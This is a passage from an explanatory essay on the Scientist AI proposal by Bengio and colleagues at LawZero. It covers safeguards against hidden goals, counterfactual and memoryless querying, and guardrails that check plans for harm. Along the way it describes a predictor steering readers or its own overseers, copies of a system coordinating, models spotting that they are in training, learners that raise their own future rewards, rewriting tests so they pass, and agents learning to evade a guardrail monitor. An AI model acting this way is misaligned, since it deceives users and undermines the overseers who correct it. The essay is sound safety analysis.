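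The data remain a weak point, because someone could select them so that even an honest predictor would steer its users towards harm. Bengio and colleagues think this would be difficult and unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not analyze deliberate attacks on the data.

### Leaving nothing to choose

The second safeguard is an objective with a single solution. If two answers to a question were equally good, a system with a hidden aim could pick the one whose effects it preferred without lowering its training score. It could thereby influence its readers, including people who might later change its data or code. If each question has only one correct probability, any such choice shows up as an error.

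Some questions have no correct probability. By definition,

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If X is impossible, the ratio is 0 divided by 0, and every answer satisfies the objective. For example, the system could give any answer to a question that assumes a company both did and did not go bankrupt. Very unlikely premises are also risky. If P(X) is one in a million, an error of one in a million in the numerator can move the answer from 0 to 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a separate check to reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

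Training only approaches the single solution. The training objective doesn't fully determine the predictions of a network that falls short of it, so the safety claim depends on what kinds of error remain after training.

### Answers about a world the predictor does not affect

The third safeguard is to ask what would happen if the answer had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted it at once. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict this from cases where its answer was actually hidden, whereas Scientist AI would infer it from its theories. In the imagined world, the answer cannot make itself come true, persuade a grader or alter a program, so the 2025 proposal offers this safeguard against reward tampering and code manipulation as well as self-fulfilling predictions.

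When asked to help design experiments, the system would favour those likely to show which theory is right. If two theories are equally likely and predict opposite results, the experiment yields one bit of information, and if they predict the same result, it yields none. Random noise that both theories expect also yields no information, which avoids the problem of the agent that kept changing the channel on a noisy television. But the system could still favour an experiment that interfered with the instruments or with its own code. To prevent this, the designers would exclude such interference and treat the system's computations as outside the imagined world.

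Rubi and Johannes doubt that answering about an imagined world is enough. Someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world in which nobody reads its answer, but choose the description for its effect on real readers. The imagined world also produces no outcomes to check the answer against, so training might favour an easily predicted version of that world over an accurate one. If the imagined world contradicts the data badly enough, its probability falls to zero and the answer is again undefined.

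In the 2026 version, the predictor instead estimates the effects of releasing a particular answer, and treats the release as an outside intervention. Suppose the answer is a forecast that a bank will fail. Someone who overheard it might infer that the bank had been weak for some time, but the predictor may revise only its view of what depositors will do next, not of the bank's past. Heitzig adds that this distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its own forecasts. If it is given hypothetical forecasts, treating them as evidence or as interventions gives the same result.

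### No memory between questions

The fourth safeguard is to start a fresh run for every question. The system keeps nothing from earlier questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. This is meant to prevent tampering that takes several steps, such as passing on a dangerous message in parts. It also makes it harder for the system to keep a goal of its own, or to protect that goal by gradually changing its code.

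Even if the system forgets, copies of it that reason alike can still follow a common plan. Christiano saw this flaw in his scheme for extracting proofs. The system may also work out from a question what it is and who is asking. The proposed remedies are to omit the AI from the question or to state in the question that the AI is disconnected from the world.

An experiment by LawZero suggests that the wording of the question may not be a model's only clue that it is being trained. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models as the models processed one sentence of a text. They either blanked out part of the activity, as a training technique called dropout does, or added random noise. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples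 to tell the two disturbances apart. Developers use dropout in training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such traces to recognize that it is being trained. The researchers asked the models about the disturbances, so the experiment doesn't show that models would use this information unprompted.

### Theories with a hidden agenda

An objective that favours honest theories could still leave some weight on dishonest ones, such as a theory that explains the data but also contains an agent with plans of its own. According to the 2025 proposal, such theories should be at a disadvantage for two reasons. First, each extra bit needed to describe the agent halves the theory's weight, so 10 bits would reduce it by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would take many more. Second, a network with limited computing power would have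 less left for accurate prediction if it used some on scheming.

These penalties make a hidden agenda less likely but do not rule it out. If a theory matches the honest one on all recorded data and differs only later, it incurs no penalty for poor predictions, so no amount of such data will expose it. The proposal calls for more research on this threat.

### Several predictors fit the same data

Rubi and Johannes describe a broader problem for any oracle that learns from historical data, which contain no case in which the oracle's own answer changed the outcome. Two oracles could therefore agree on every past share price and differ once investors start acting on their forecasts. One, which Rubi and Johannes call *consequence-blind*, would forecast as if its answer had no effect. The other, which they call *consequence-aware*, would look for the forecast that makes prices most predictable.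 Rubi and Johannes think complete consequence-blindness would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to train for it.

Consequence-invariance does not settle the matter, because it describes how developers train the system, while consequence-blindness describes the system they get. A training process that never rewards influence could still produce a predictor that seeks it. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would be very improbable, and give a bound:

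P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Possible predictors are grouped by how far they are from the objective's solution. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument rests on reasons to think the actual values are small.

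The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten approvals from a safety check, and the check wrongly grants each with probability 0.1. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of all ten is one in ten billion. If one fault causes all of them, the probability could be close to one in ten. Bengio and colleagues expect few predictors to have such a fault, and they exclude harm that a single honest mistake could cause.

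The case for a small C is that training never directly favours dangerous predictors, though it might do so indirectly. Predicting people well requires some understanding of planning and deception, and a network could develop its own planner while learning this. Bengio and colleagues answer that a dangerous planner would either appear in the explanations the system has to give or make its predictions worse. They concede that the network may contain beliefs that it can't express in words, so the explanations would not reveal everything.

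### When answers shape the next round of data

A fixed dataset becomes out of date, so Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later observations, including the effects of earlier answers, as long as these go into a new training run. A predictor then can't gain from its own answers during training, but a feedback loop remains across runs because its answers affect the world and therefore the data used to train the next predictor.

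Part of the problem is ordinary error from incomplete data. If the data contain a company's profit but not the forecast that raised it, the next predictor will attribute the rise to something else. Recording which forecasts people read would help, since a predictor given those records can learn what effect the forecasts had.

The loop can also give a learning system an incentive to change the data it will later receive, which is called auto-induced distributional shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with learners that were supposed to maximize only the current step's reward. At each step, the learner could defect, which gave more reward immediately, or cooperate, which increased the reward at the next step. If defecting adds 0.5 now and cooperating adds 1 to the next step, a learner that always defects gets 0.5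 per step and one that always cooperates gets 1. A learner that maximizes only the current step's reward should still defect every time.

The researchers then added an outer layer of training that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. Some learners began to cooperate. The inner training still used only the present reward, but the outer layer compared results over many steps, so learners that had raised their own future rewards scored higher. In a simulated service that recommended articles, the same kind of selection improved performance partly by changing the users. Q-learning also sometimes failed the test by cooperating.

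To fix this, they rotated the learners among several copies of the environment, so that each one faced a situation another had created. A learner that improved the next step then helped a different learner, and the methods that had failed the test passed it.

Consequence-invariance forbids this kind of outer layer, but an AI company can recreate it without writing any code. If it withdraws predictors whose forecasts disappoint customers and builds on those whose forecasts come true, it is selecting partly for influence. To follow the rule strictly, developers would have to ignore some of the evidence companies normally use to compare products.

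### Asking for a plan

An honest predictor can still recommend tampering. Suppose a programmer asks which plan is most likely to make a program pass all its tests. Repairing the code has a 70 percent chance of success and rewriting the tests has a 99 percent chance, so the correct answer is to rewrite the tests. A person or program that always carries out the predictor's top suggestion will behave like an agent that maximises reward, even though the predictor itself doesn't have the goal of passing the tests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that requests for plans could bring back dangerous instrumental goals, even without a formal reward.

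A user can turn the predictor into an agent with a short program. It queries the predictor for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The program supplies the memory, the goal and the ability to act that the designers left out. A user can do the same with a language model trained only to continue text by writing a goal into the prompt and acting on the output.

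The proposed defence is a *guardrail*, in which the predictor estimates the harm an answer or action might do before anyone releases it. It checks a plan against every plausible reading of the safety rules and can reject the plan if even one reading forbids it. This could prevent the system from rewriting the tests, since "make the tests pass" plausibly means "repair the code".

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. The guardrail then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, and the system declines to answer. It also estimates the chance of harm if it says nothing, so that it doesn't refuse because of dangers it can't affect. Bengio and colleagues compare the two by their log-odds. If the chance without an answer were 1 percent,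 the difference would be

ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 3.7

and the system would refuse if this exceeded a threshold its designers had set.

Someone who obtains the predictor without the guardrail can use it to build an unguarded agent, so the 2025 proposal also calls for security measures, laws and treaties. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, questions written to fool the predictor, or the safety of agents that developers build on it.

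LawZero also wants to use the guardrail to monitor other companies' agents, which again raises the problem of protecting a scorer from the agent it scores. An agent that the guardrail keeps blocking has a reason to make its actions look harmless. Under the 2025 proposal, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If developers also trained the agent on the guardrail's decisions, the agent could learn to evade the guardrail, as the apple-collecting agents learned to move their blocks without alerting a detector.

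### What exists so far

LawZero's funding has grown, but its Scientist AI is still in development. Yoshua Bengio founded the organisation in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, LawZero (2026) announced. The experiment with disturbed activity tested existing language models, not a Scientist AI.

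Some of the components exist on a small scale. Researchers have trained neural networks called GFlowNets, which generate candidates with probability proportional to a score, to propose causal theories with roughly the right probabilities. When the 2025 proposal appeared, they had done this only for short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than leading language models. For contextualisation, Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting must achieve but do not give a complete method. The short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. This would be quicker, but such a model has already learned to imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid by training from scratch.

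A system can be useful without pursuing goals in the world. The 2025 proposal cites programs that predict how proteins fold, which have advanced biology without acting as agents. But these programs are narrow tools, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to answer questions on any subject.

Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could in principle retain the abilities of a language model built with the same kind of network, data and computing power, though they have not tested this. They reason that the predictor can estimate how likely each possible next word is after any piece of text, which recovers the predictions a language model makes.

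Even if Bengio and colleagues are right, their comparison is with a model that has learned only to predict text. Developers then train such models with rewards, which is how coding agents learn to complete long tasks. Even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. Scientist AI would have to attempt a task of that length through a separate program that queried it about each step and checked its answers for harm. In their argument about predicting text, Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much slower or less capable this would make the system.
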